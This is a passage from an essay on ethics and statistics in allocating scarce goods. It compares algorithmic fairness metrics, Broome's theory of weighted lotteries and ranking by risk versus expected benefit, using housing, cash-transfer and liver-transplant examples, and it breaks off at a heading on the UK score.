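Applying Beigang's approach to the two-group table suggests that the office should collect better information. With perfect predictions, the 400 flats would go to the 400 people who would otherwise become homeless, 260 in A and 140 in B, and recall would be 100% in both groups. But nobody can predict homelessness perfectly, and the office has to allocate the flats now. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023), object to treating a prediction as fair or unfair in itself, because decisions are what affect people's lives. The longer version of the paper applies fairness to the prediction and the decision rule together. On that view, the recall gap in the table reflects the office's choices, even if the model is as good as it can be. This seems the better way to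 judge an office that has to act on imperfect scores, while Beigang's distinction is more useful for deciding what to fix.

Recall also treats every place as equally useful. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, compared two ways of measuring what homelessness services do for a group. Improvement is how much better off people are than they would be with the least helpful service for them, and regret is how much worse off they are than they would be with the most helpful one.

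Suppose the best service would raise families' chance of leaving homelessness by 30 percentage points over the worst one, and single people's by 10. If families gain 15 points on average and single people gain 8, families do better on improvement, which is the gain over the worst service. Single people do better on regret, which is the shortfall from the best service, because they are 2 points short and families are 15 short. Mashiat and colleagues prove that two groups can be equal on both measures only if the most they could gain is the same on average. In the records of a regional homelessness system, the two measures disagreed about whether the actual allocation had favoured households with children.

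Economists often judge a policy by asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, conclude that this approach is fundamentally different from the fairness criteria used for algorithms. The two-group table shows how the two can favor different policies. If a flat always prevents homelessness, ranking by risk leaves 110 people homeless in A and 90 in B, while equal recall leaves about 143 homeless in A and 77 in B. Someone who did not know which group they would be in would face a lower overall risk under ranking by risk, and would avoid the higher risk that people in A face under equal recall.

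Comparing groups also leaves out differences within them. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) identify this as one of three limits of the leading definitions of fairness. When the office equalises recall, 66 people in A at 50% risk lose flats to 66 people in B at 20% risk. One of those people in A could ask why she should go without a flat so that two averages match. The office could reply that people in B had too small a chance of getting one, but that reply concerns other people, and she may have a claim of her own to the flat.

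## Need, benefit, waiting time and lotteries as grounds for a claim

When the woman in group A asks why she should go without a flat so that two averages match, she is appealing to a claim. A claim is a moral reason, owed to a particular person, for giving that person the good. Comparing recall between groups cannot settle whether she has a claim, because recall measures only the share of people in need who get flats, not the reasons for giving a flat to any of them.

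Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, found that the usual measures of group fairness share little with philosophers' theories of who should get what. Their example is an employment agency that predicts which jobseekers will still be out of work after six months and uses the predictions to decide who gets training. They found only two links. First, measures such as equal recall resemble equality of opportunity, the principle that equally qualified people should have an equal chance at a position. But Kuppler and colleagues see no reason why staying unemployed, or finding work, should entitle anyone to fewer errors. Second, giving men and women training at the same rate resembles luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off through bad luck. But if employers discriminate against women, women will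 stay unemployed for longer, and equal rates will not reflect their greater need.

None of the measures they examined reflects the view that everyone should have enough, or that the worst-off should come first. They recommend that the model describe the world as accurately as possible, injustices included, and that officials build their moral views into the rule for allocating places. Officials would also choose what the model predicts. This choice settles much of the moral question, since an agency that chooses to predict unemployment has already decided to allocate places by need.

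### Eight principles for scarce medicine

Doctors have debated such rules for longer than software developers have. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight simple principles for sharing out goods such as organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds. The middle column of the table applies each principle to allocating a single flat.

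| Principle | Who would get the flat | Verdict for medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Anyone on the list, with equal chances | Include |
| First come, first served | Whoever applied earliest | Exclude |
| Sickest first | Whoever is in most danger now | Exclude |
| Youngest first | Whoever has lived the fewest years | Include |
| Save the most lives | A family before a single person | Include |
| Prognosis | Whoever would gain the most from it | Include |
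| Instrumental value | Someone whose work others depend on | Include in some public health emergencies |
| Reciprocity | Someone who has made sacrifices for others | Include for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

"Include" means that the principle should be part of a mixed system, because Persad and colleagues think no principle is good enough alone. Their own system favours younger people who have not yet had a full life, and also considers prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and instrumental value. They think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a baby, partly because the 20-year-old has plans under way, so their system does not simply put the youngest first.

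Need is how badly off someone is without the good. Ranking people by their risk without help is a version of "sickest first", which Persad and colleagues reject because, they argue, it ignores how much the treatment will help and mistakes being ill now for being worst off. Giving a liver to someone who is acutely ill can mean passing over a healthier person whose disease is progressing and who may end up worse off. Putting that person second makes sense only if another liver will be available later, and when livers are always scarce, giving them a later one means denying it to someone else.

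The objection also applies to allocating flats, though less strongly. Allegheny County's housing score predicts only the next twelve months, so it can miss a tenant who is slowly falling into debt. But waiting for a flat is rarely fatal, and the tenant can apply again when things get worse.

Benefit is how much better off someone would be with the good. Persad and colleagues think it plainly wrong to choose at random between a patient who would gain 40 years of life and one who would gain four months. Yet allocating by total benefit can also be unjust, because it may favour giving an extra year to someone who has already lived many years rather than to someone who has lived few.

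Past or future contribution to society is the most dangerous ground for a claim. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle chose who would get scarce dialysis machines, partly by judging patients' social worth. They favoured parents and churchgoers, and critics said that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure. Persad and colleagues still accept some claims based on contribution. For example, someone who donated an organ took a serious risk for someone else, and may deserve priority if they later need one.

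### Does waiting give someone a claim?

Many people think a queue is fair because it ignores who is in it. The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung and intensive-care doctors, has called first come, first served a natural lottery. Persad and colleagues disagree, because well-off people hear about things sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or childcare. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that a deliberate lottery can be better than a natural one if people suspect the natural one is biased. There was nonetheless a considerable public outcry when the English city of Brighton and Hove began allocating school places by lottery.

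A queue can also miss the people in most need, as Vajiac and colleagues found when they compared their model with an approximation of Allegheny County's queue for rent help.

Time spent waiting can still matter if the person suffered during it. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argues that people who have suffered more in the past have a stronger claim to be spared future pain. On this view, a man who has slept in shelters for six years has a claim that a woman who has waited six years in a comfortable spare room does not. His years in shelters may well raise his risk score, but only because they help predict what will happen to him in the next year.

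### Broome's theory of fairness

The British philosopher John Broome has an influential account of how to weigh competing claims. On his account, a right settles what to do, and a benefit to one person can be fully outweighed by a larger benefit to another, but a claim persists even when someone else gets the good. Need, merit and desert can all ground claims, and Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two tenants have claims of strength 60 and 40 to a $1,000 rent fund, fairness requires giving one $600 and the other $400.

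Fairness in this sense concerns only how people fare relative to each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that an office would be perfectly fair to two people with equal claims to a flat if it left the flat empty. The reason to give somebody the flat must therefore be something other than fairness, such as the good it would do. Once the office gives it to one of them, the outcome is partly unfair to the other, because the flat cannot usefully be divided.

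Broome (1984) argues in *Selecting people randomly* that a utilitarian approach, which looks only at total benefit, cannot explain when fairness requires random selection. He proposes that a chance of getting the good is a surrogate for getting it. Two people with equal claims should have equal chances. As Sharadin (2016) sets out the theory in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, fairness calls for a weighted lottery when claims are unequal, with each person's chance reflecting the relative strength of their claim.

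### One flat, two people

Suppose an office has one flat and two applicants, Ana and Ben, whose claims rest only on need. Without the flat, Ana has a 60% chance of being homeless within the year and Ben has a 40% chance, so their claims are 60 and 40.

| Rule | Ana's chance of the flat | Ben's chance of the flat | Chance that the flat prevents homelessness | Chance that Ben loses five times in a row |
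|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest claim first | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Weighted lottery | 60% | 40% | 52% | 8% |

The fourth column comes from multiplying each person's chance of getting the flat by their risk and adding the two results. For the weighted lottery, that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The last column is for a case in which five agencies, each with one thing to give, separately choose between Ana and Ben using the same scores.

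Giving the flat to Ana prevents the most homelessness, but it treats Ben as if he had no claim. The coin toss treats Ben's claim of 40 as equal to Ana's claim of 60. The weighted lottery avoids both faults, but on average it prevents only slightly more homelessness than the coin toss.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on whether having had a chance still matters to someone who loses the draw. If Ben loses, he is as badly housed as if the office had never considered him. Broome's defenders can answer that before the draw he had a 40% chance of a home, which had real value, and that under the first rule he would have had no chance. Someone who cares only about where people end up will find this unconvincing.

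### Should the numbers count?

Sometimes the choice is between helping one person and helping several, such as when a large flat could house either a single applicant or a family of five. In a 1977 essay, the philosopher John Taurek argued that the difference in numbers should not settle such choices. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, describes Taurek's example, in which six people need a life-saving drug. David needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek said he would toss a coin, which would give each of the six a 50% chance of getting the drug.

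Taurek argues that David would be allowed to save himself if the choice were his, so a stranger who chooses must be allowed to save him too. Parfit replies that David's permission is to save his own life, which a stranger who saves David isn't doing. Taurek also argues that nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses. Five deaths are five separate losses, each as bad for its victim as David's would be for him. Parfit answers that a person can sensibly judge fifty mild headaches of her own to be worse than one migraine, and that "more suffering" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each.

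These replies may not persuade someone who already sides with Taurek, so *Save the Five* starts from something such a person is likely to accept. Suppose six people will die unless a ship comes. Yesterday a roll of a die sent one of them to a small island and the other five to a big one. The rescuer has one ship and doesn't know who is where.

Any one of them, say Alex, has a five in six chance of being on the big island. If Alex were the only person involved, the rescuer should clearly choose the option that gives him a five in six chance of rescue over the one that gives him one in six. The same is true of each of the others, so the better option for each of the six is to send the ship to the big island. Someone who denies that the rescuer must do this has to accept that it can be fine to pass up a better chance for Alex even when taking it would not lower anyone else's chance.

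Taurek's defenders can say that the rescuer may ignore the numbers once she knows who is on which island, but then they have to say what kind of knowledge matters. It would be odd if it were enough to learn that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order. *Save the Five* leaves open that knowing the six people well might make a difference.

An office that adopts a rule for allocating flats is much like the rescuer who has not seen the die, since it doesn't yet know who will apply. Taurek himself saw little wrong with a policy of saving the greater number if everyone concerned could have agreed to it in advance, because it would raise each person's chances. The comparison is imperfect because people with few official records could guess that a risk score will rank them low, so they would have a reason to reject the rule, unlike the six on the islands.

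Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Others prefer a lottery weighted by group size, which gives the group of five a five in six chance of being saved. This saves 4.3 people on average, compared with 3 for a coin toss and 5 for always saving the larger group. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe such proposals as a balance between two kinds of fairness, comparative and absolute.

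### The case for randomising scores

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to statistical models. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. When there are fewer places than people with claims to them, the institution must leave some claims unsatisfied.
2. Fairness requires that people with stronger claims have better chances, and that stronger claims do not completely override weaker ones.
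3. Giving the places to the top scorers leaves everyone below the threshold with no chance, however strong their claim.
4. Scores are uncertain estimates of claims, so a fixed ranking also commits the institution to its mistakes.
5. When several institutions use similar scores, or one decision affects the next, the same people lose again and again.
6. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims avoids these problems, and if it covers only some of the places, it costs little in accuracy.
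7. So institutions should often randomise part of such allocations.

The second premise comes from Broome, and someone who rejects it could still accept the fourth and fifth. As an example of the fifth, Jain and colleagues mention that over 60% of the hundred largest US companies get automated hiring tools from the same supplier, and those tools could reject the same applicant at all of them. This worry is weaker for housing, where one county office usually runs the only list. But an applicant can score just below the threshold every month, and a monthly lottery would eventually give her a good chance of housing.

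The third premise describes nearly every score-based programme, but it conflicts with common sense in extreme cases. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 1% chance, a weighted lottery would give the kidney to the second patient one time in a hundred. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised a similar objection to Broome, comparing a patient who would die without a medicine with one who would only lose a finger. He thought it would be very unfair if the second patient won the medicine.

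Jain and colleagues accept the objection and propose a partial lottery. In their main version, the institution gives half the places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the other half among the people next on the list. The number of people in the draw equals the total number of places. This answers the objection but fits poorly with the proposal's second premise, because people further down the list also have claims but get no chance. The partial lottery is better understood as a compromise between fairness and total benefit than as a requirement of Broome's theory.

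### What a lottery costs

The invented housing office gave its 100 flats to the applicants with the highest scores, and so housed 60 of the 120 who would otherwise have become homeless. A lottery with equal chances would house about 30 of them. A lottery weighted by score would house about 40, because the 200 people at 15% would win more than a quarter of the flats. If the office gave the first 50 flats to the people at 70% and allocated the rest by a weighted lottery among the 150 people at 50% and 30%, it would house about 54. Six more people would then become homeless than if the office worked down the list, but each of the 100 people at 30% would have about a 29% chance of a flat.

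Six people is a large loss, but the invented scores fall in big steps, and real ones usually bunch together near the threshold. Jain and colleagues tested their method on Swiss records from 2003 of unemployed people who had received no support. They imagined an agency that had places for a quarter of these people and wanted to reach those who would be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the top scorers gave a precision of about 63%, and the partial lottery lowered precision by 0.8%.

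They also tried using disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw. They trained eleven models, each on a different random half of the data. Everyone whom all eleven put in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's chance depended on how many models had put them there. With one type of model, the agency drew lots for 32% of its places, and precision fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a type that varied more from one training run to the next, it drew lots for 74% of the places, and precision fell by 1.4 points.

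A critic could still object that a lottery ignores evidence when scores differ slightly, for example when one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 49% chance. Jain and colleagues reply that the lottery may lose no real information, since nobody knows the true chances that precisely. Boyle (1997), in *Organizations selecting people*, had similarly argued to the Royal Statistical Society that selectors should treat people as equals if they cannot measurably tell them apart.

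The reply is only partly right. A calibrated score is still useful when one person's survival is uncertain, because across many such pairs the patients at 51% will survive slightly more often than those at 49%. In the Swiss tests, every kind of lottery lowered precision a little. The reply is stronger when the order is arbitrary, as when retraining the model on different records would put the second patient first. In that case the two scores give little information about either patient. An office can check this by retraining its model before it decides how wide the draw should be.

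Some philosophers reject Broome's account because nobody can calculate how strong a person's claim is. Jain and colleagues point out that any method of sharing out goods faces this problem, including ranking people by benefit. That is true, but a ranking needs only the order of the claims, while a weighted lottery also needs the size of the gaps between them. If the office used the square of each score as the weight, Ana's chance against Ben would rise from 60% to 69%, and a risk model can't determine which weight is right. Giving people close to the threshold equal chances would avoid having to choose a weight.

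Jain and colleagues also argue that human inconsistency is not random enough to replace a lottery. Two caseworkers may disagree about the same applicant, but if both are biased against the same group, that group will keep losing out. A real lottery is also hard to corrupt, and it would let an office compare winners with losers to learn whether its help works.

### Why lotteries look wrong for penalties

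Suppose one person committed a burglary, and there is a 60% chance that it was Ana and a 40% chance that it was Ben. It would be grotesque for a court to decide by lottery which of them to jail, whether or not the lottery was weighted. Jailing Ana because her probability is higher would hardly be better. The court should acquit both, since neither probability is proof of guilt.

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because courts have to assess each defendant separately, not in comparison with others. A place in prison is not a good that innocent and guilty people both have some claim to, with one claim stronger than the other. An innocent person has a right not to be there, and a 40% chance of going free would not be a substitute for respecting that right. Judges also have no quota to fill, so they are not allocating a scarce resource.

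A lottery can sometimes be appropriate for burdens too. Persad and colleagues list military conscription among its uses. If an army needs 1,000 conscripts and 5,000 people are equally fit to serve, all of them have the same claim to be spared, but only 4,000 can be. Drawing lots respects those equal claims, as it does for flats. It would be wrong to use the draw to conscript someone who was exempt.

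A lottery can therefore choose among people when there is already enough reason to burden each of them, but it cannot supply that reason. For example, a county might have twenty child-protection reports that each justify an investigation but only enough caseworkers for ten visits. Drawing lots among reports with nearly equal scores would give each of those children a fair chance of protection, and the county could still tell a visited parent what the allegation was. If it drew lots among all families, it could tell her only that her family had been drawn.

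## Ranking by risk or by expected benefit

When the office chose between Ana and Ben, a flat was certain to prevent homelessness, so the person at higher risk also had more to gain. Real help is less reliable, and rent money may keep one tenant housed but only delay another's eviction by a month. If the effect of help varies like this, an office has to decide whether to rank people by how badly they would do without help or by how much help would improve their situation.

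### Baseline risk and expected benefit

Let Y be 1 if a person has the bad outcome and 0 if not. Write Y(0) for the person's outcome without help, Y(1) for the outcome with help, and X for what the office knows about the person, such as past shelter stays. E[… | X] means the average among people with the same X. Baseline risk is the share of those people who would have the bad outcome if nobody helped them:

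E[Y(0) | X]

The effect of help is the average difference it makes to them, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

The expected benefit of help is how much it raises the probability of a good outcome, such as having a job, or lowers the probability of a bad one. Someone whose risk of homelessness would fall from 0.50 to 0.20 with help has an expected benefit of 0.30.

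Baseline risk is easier to estimate than benefit. Allegheny County's analysts could estimate it from the outcomes of housing applicants who got no place. To estimate benefit, they would also need to know how similar people fared with a place. A randomised trial can show this because chance decides who gets help. In ordinary records, the people who got help may be those whom caseworkers thought most likely to succeed, which would make the help look more effective than it was. Statisticians call this confounding.

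### When the two rankings agree

Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit produce the same list when benefit rises with risk. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that halves every patient's risk, so the patients at highest risk gain most. But a treatment could instead halve the odds, meaning the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of avoiding it.

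| Risk without help | Benefit if help halves the risk | Benefit if help halves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 17 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points |

If help halves everyone's odds of a bad outcome, people at medium risk gain most, so ranking by highest risk puts the wrong people first. A standard logistic regression assumes that help changes everyone's odds by the same proportion, unless its designers let the effect vary with risk. Philipona and colleagues think many medical treatments do not work this way.

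Some decisions need only a forecast. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, repeat a parable about someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. She only needs to know whether it will rain, because she already knows what an umbrella does. A doctor prescribing a drug also needs to know what the drug will do for this patient. A forecast is enough to decide who gets help if the help works for nearly everyone who would otherwise have the bad outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest this could be true of Los Angeles County's payments to prevent homelessness, if the payments are extremely effective.

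### Two places and three people

Suppose a rent-support programme has two places and three applicants, Carl, Dina and Evan.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Dina | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Evan | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Ranking by risk gives the places to Carl and Dina and prevents 0.35 bad outcomes on average, while ranking by benefit gives them to Dina and Evan and prevents 0.45. Over 100 such groups, ten more people would keep their homes. Dina gets a place either way, so the rankings differ only in whether they choose Carl or Evan. Evan's benefit is three times as large as Carl's, so an official who still prefers Carl has to count a gain to him as more than three times as important as the same gain to Evan.

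Expected precision and recall are both higher for the worse list, at 65% and 81% for Carl and Dina compared with 40% and 50% for Dina and Evan. Both measures count Carl as a correct selection whenever he would have become homeless without help, even though help would prevent only one in sixteen of those cases. The earlier result that the list with the most correct selections is best holds only if a place does the same good for everyone who needs it.

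### When the people at highest risk gain least

Carl's figures are invented, but real programmes can have the same problem. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, an organisation that applies behavioural research, tested texts and emails reminding community-college students to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used the 2017 trial to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had sent reminders to only half the students.

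| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Students picked at random | Half |
| Students with the largest estimated benefit | 68% |
| Students picked by a simple model of risk and benefit | 75% |

The estimates in the third row came from a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly divides students into similar groups and compares those who got reminders with those who did not. The model in the last row started from each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder and assumed that reminders multiplied everyone's odds by the same amount, so it favoured students whose predicted chance was neither high nor low.

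Choosing students by lottery would have done better than ranking them by risk. Athey and colleagues think the reminders worked best on students who were already close to applying, and that a text message was unlikely to persuade those who were unlikely to apply. Students who had dropped out before the reminders went out responded less. But the reminders were weak help, and the trial measured whether students met a non-binding deadline. The students least likely to apply were not necessarily the poorest, so the trial provides little evidence on whether poverty should give someone priority.

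A better test of that comes from western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, or three-quarters of a typical household's yearly spending, to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied 4,749 eligible households. They used 16 facts about each household to predict how much its members would consume without the money and how much the money would raise the household's consumption. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly.

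The most deprived half of households consumed 45% less per person than the half with the most to gain from the cash, but the cash raised household consumption by 64% more in the latter group. Household size was by far the best predictor of both deprivation and gains. Larger households were less deprived without the cash and also gained more from it, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. The most deprived households were more likely to have a young or elderly head.

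The answer depended partly on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the more deprived households gained more. But every household got the same sum whatever its size, and the index measures something closer to food per person, so it makes gains in large households look smaller. When Haushofer and colleagues used the household's total food consumption instead, the conflict between targeting the most deprived households and targeting those that gain most returned.

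### Whether an agency can estimate benefit

Ranking by benefit helps only if the agency can tell who will benefit. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) examined this with data from five randomised trials.

| Trial | Help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor families in India | A large one-off grant | Household spending |
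| US job training | A supported work programme | Income in 1978 |
| Surgery patients | A liquorice solution | Throat pain after four hours |
| Chronic headache | Acupuncture | Severity after a year |
| Tennessee kindergartens | Classes of 13–17, not 22–25 | Test scores |

Researchers trained a model on the control group of each of several trials to predict how people would do without help. In most trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more from help, but in the job-training trial the benefit did not change with risk. The estimates were so uncertain that there was very little statistically significant evidence of a link between risk and benefit in any trial.

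Next, they ranked people by predicted benefit and compared the results with a ranking by risk. Ranking by benefit was clearly better only in the Tennessee trial. It also looked better in the job-training trial, but the margins of error overlapped, and in the other three trials neither method was clearly better. Ranking by risk tended to beat a random choice, though never by a statistically clear margin.

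Many agencies have records but no trial data, so Sharma and Wilder also simulated confounding. They deleted up to 40% of the data, removing the treated people with the largest estimated benefits and the untreated people with the smallest. In Tennessee, the advantage of ranking by benefit shrank as they deleted more data, until the two methods performed equally well. Where ranking by benefit had no advantage before the deletions, confounding made little difference.

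They then simulated an agency that could predict benefit well, ranking people by an estimate that used each person's actual outcome, which no agency could know in advance. Ranking by benefit now did significantly better than ranking by risk in all five trials. Even with severe confounding, it did at least as well when all gains counted equally. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of large, detailed datasets, and that agencies should worry less about bias in their records.

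The first half of this finding is more useful to an agency deciding what to do now, because the data from most real trials were not good enough. The second half probably overstates what better data could achieve, because people's outcomes differ partly by luck, and an estimate that uses those outcomes captures that luck too.

As a middle course, an agency with a small trial can first estimate everyone's baseline risk and then use the trial only to learn how benefit changes with risk. With twenty facts about each person, this method requires estimating 25 numbers, compared with 42 for a model in which every fact can change the benefit. In simulated trials of 500 to 5,000 people, Philipona and colleagues found that the simpler method usually gave better estimates of benefit, though its advantage shrank as the trials got larger. The best model for the student reminders used this simpler method.

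The drawback is that two people with the same risk always get the same estimated benefit. If one tenant is behind on rent because she lost her job last month and another because he can no longer live alone, a single payment may help her far more. Without a trial, ranking by risk may be the best an agency can do. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes that ranking by risk can compete with ranking by benefit when risk and benefit are strongly correlated, or when samples are too small to estimate benefit.

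### Burdens that do not deter

Kentucky's unemployment service found an easy way to collect evidence while using a score. From 1994, it scored claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to draw benefits. Each local office required the people with the highest scores to attend services such as job-search workshops. When an office had room for only some of the people with the same score, it drew lots among them. In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, Black, Smith and colleagues (2002) compared 1,236 claimants chosen by lot to attend with 745 who were exempted. The first group claimed benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks and later earned about $1,000 more.

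Liu and colleagues use this programme as an example of how ranking by predicted duration can go wrong. Black and colleagues found no systematic link between a claimant's score and the size of the programme's effect. It seemed to do most for people who would otherwise have been out of work for a moderate time. The evidence on scores is limited because the lotteries for different scores mostly took place in different offices, so a comparison of scores is partly a comparison of offices.

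Much of the effect came before anyone attended a workshop. People stopped claiming at about the time they received the letter telling them to attend. Black and colleagues call the requirement a "stick" for some claimants, because it made staying on benefits more of a burden. It worked best on people who could readily do something else.

A penalty meant to deter has the same limit, because it can't change the behaviour of someone who will offend regardless or who would never offend. If Carl, Dina and Evan were defendants, and the table showed how an ankle monitor changed their chances of missing court, monitoring Carl would restrict his freedom for a drop of only five percentage points. Detention is more like the umbrella, because a person in jail cannot skip court. It removes nearly all of the risk until trial, so it reduces risk most for the people whose risk is highest.

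Cook County, Illinois, for a time used the Public Safety Assessment to recommend supervised release, including electronic monitoring, for defendants above certain risk levels. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision there reduced missed court dates slightly more for higher-risk defendants. The effect varied more by race than by risk, and was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for black or Hispanic ones. Ranking by risk could therefore place black defendants under supervision that did relatively little to get them to court. Liu and colleagues caution that their analysis is too limited to settle policy.

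Ranking defendants by how easily they can be deterred would be a mistake. Dina would be the first to wear a monitor because she responds well to threats, although Carl is more likely to miss court. Giving Dina a flat because it will help her benefits her, whereas making her wear a monitor because it will work on her burdens her for other people's benefit. A court should require evidence that a burden works before imposing it on anyone, but that evidence does not show that Dina should bear it.

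### Does need count whatever the benefit?

Many people would still give Carl the place because he is in the most trouble. They may think that a gain to someone badly off is worth more than the same gain to someone better off. This view, which gives priority to the worst off, can be expressed in numbers.

Sharma and Wilder compared ranking by risk with ranking by benefit while giving more weight to people at higher risk. Using the estimates made with hindsight, they found that ranking by benefit still did better in all five trials when someone at the 75th percentile of risk counted twice as much as someone at the 25th. They also judged the results by multiplying everyone's outcomes together, which makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone who has little. By this measure, ranking by risk did better only in the Indian trial, when confounding was severe.

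They then looked for the weight at which ranking by risk would do better. Where ranking by benefit had an advantage, the person at the 75th percentile usually had to count at least 4.5 times as much as the person at the 25th. That figure relies partly on the hindsight estimates, so it may be too high. With ordinary predictions in the Tennessee trial, the ratio was about 12 when they deleted 5% of the data and about 2 when they deleted 40%. In the Indian and throat-pain trials, ranking by risk needed no extra weight, because ranking by ordinary predictions of benefit did no better.

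The Kenyan study reached a similar result. It used welfare functions, formulas that count an extra dollar as worth more to a poorer household. Within the usual range of these formulas, a planner would choose at least as many of the households that would gain most as of the most deprived households. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". How much extra weight to give poorer households is a moral question that someone has to answer when writing the system's objective.

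Someone could reject weights and say that the neediest person has a claim to come first, however little the help would do. Sharma and Wilder accept that ranking by vulnerability may suit a policymaker who does not judge programmes only by their effects on welfare. Taken literally, though, this view has an awkward result. If Carl's benefit fell from 0.05 to 0.01, preferring him to Evan would mean counting his gain more than 15 times as much as Evan's. If it fell to zero, no weight would be enough, and putting Carl first would give him a useless payment while Evan lost a good chance of keeping his home. Carl needs a home, and a payment that doesn't help him keep one does not meet that need.

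A more plausible version of the view is that the office has measured benefit too narrowly. A flat may give a man six warm months even if he is homeless again by the end of the year, and pain relief helps a dying patient even though it won't keep them alive. The remedy is to count these benefits when ranking people.

Someone's expected benefit may also be low because other institutions have failed them. Haushofer and colleagues note that members of ethnic or religious minorities and households headed by women may lack the opportunities that let others make the most of a cash grant. Under a ranking by benefit, they would then miss out because of those disadvantages. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the households that gain most from it while other programmes work to remove the barriers facing the most deprived. On this approach, Carl's need is a strong reason to find help that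 works for him. But if the office has only rent money to give, it still has to choose between him and Evan, as transplant services must choose between the patient closest to death and the one who would live longest with the organ.

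## Organ matching by urgency and by years of life gained

Transplant services have used formulas to choose between such patients for more than twenty years. In the United States, a score ranks most people who need a liver by how soon they are likely to die without one. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has ranked most of its adult patients by how much longer they would live with a particular liver than without it. Organ matching is the longest test of explicit scores for rationing a scarce good, and both countries publish their rules and record who dies on the waiting list.

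### Ranking by urgency

Until 2002, US doctors sorted patients with chronic liver disease into three broad groups. The groups depended partly on signs that doctors judge by eye, such as confusion caused by the disease, and time on the waiting list also counted for a lot. Researchers then found that waiting time had no link to the risk of dying on the list. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules, replaced the groups with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD). The original formula uses three blood tests:

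MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine builds up when the kidneys fail. "ln" is the natural logarithm, so a rise from 1 to 2 adds as much as a rise from 2 to 4. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 scores 17. If her creatinine rises to 2, she scores 22.

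MELD scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means a greater risk of dying from liver failure in the next three months, according to the medical news site ConsultantLive. MELD therefore measures baseline risk over a very short period and does not account for how long the patient would live after a transplant.

The blood tests can understate someone's need. Women tend to have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. The current version, MELD 3.0, adds about 1.3 points for women. According to OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, a hospital can also ask for a higher score if it thinks a patient's score does not reflect how urgently they need a liver, and a national board decides whether to grant it.

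Liver cancer is the main example of urgency that the MELD score misses. A small tumour can grow beyond treatment while the rest of the liver still works well, so the patient's score stays low. US policy has long given these patients extra priority, but too much of it. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that, even after several cuts to their priority, liver cancer patients wait less, are more likely to get a transplant and die less often on the list than other patients. It suggests ranking both groups by a single benefit score, but notes that some people are uncomfortable with letting predictions of survival after a transplant decide who is treated.

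### How the UK score works

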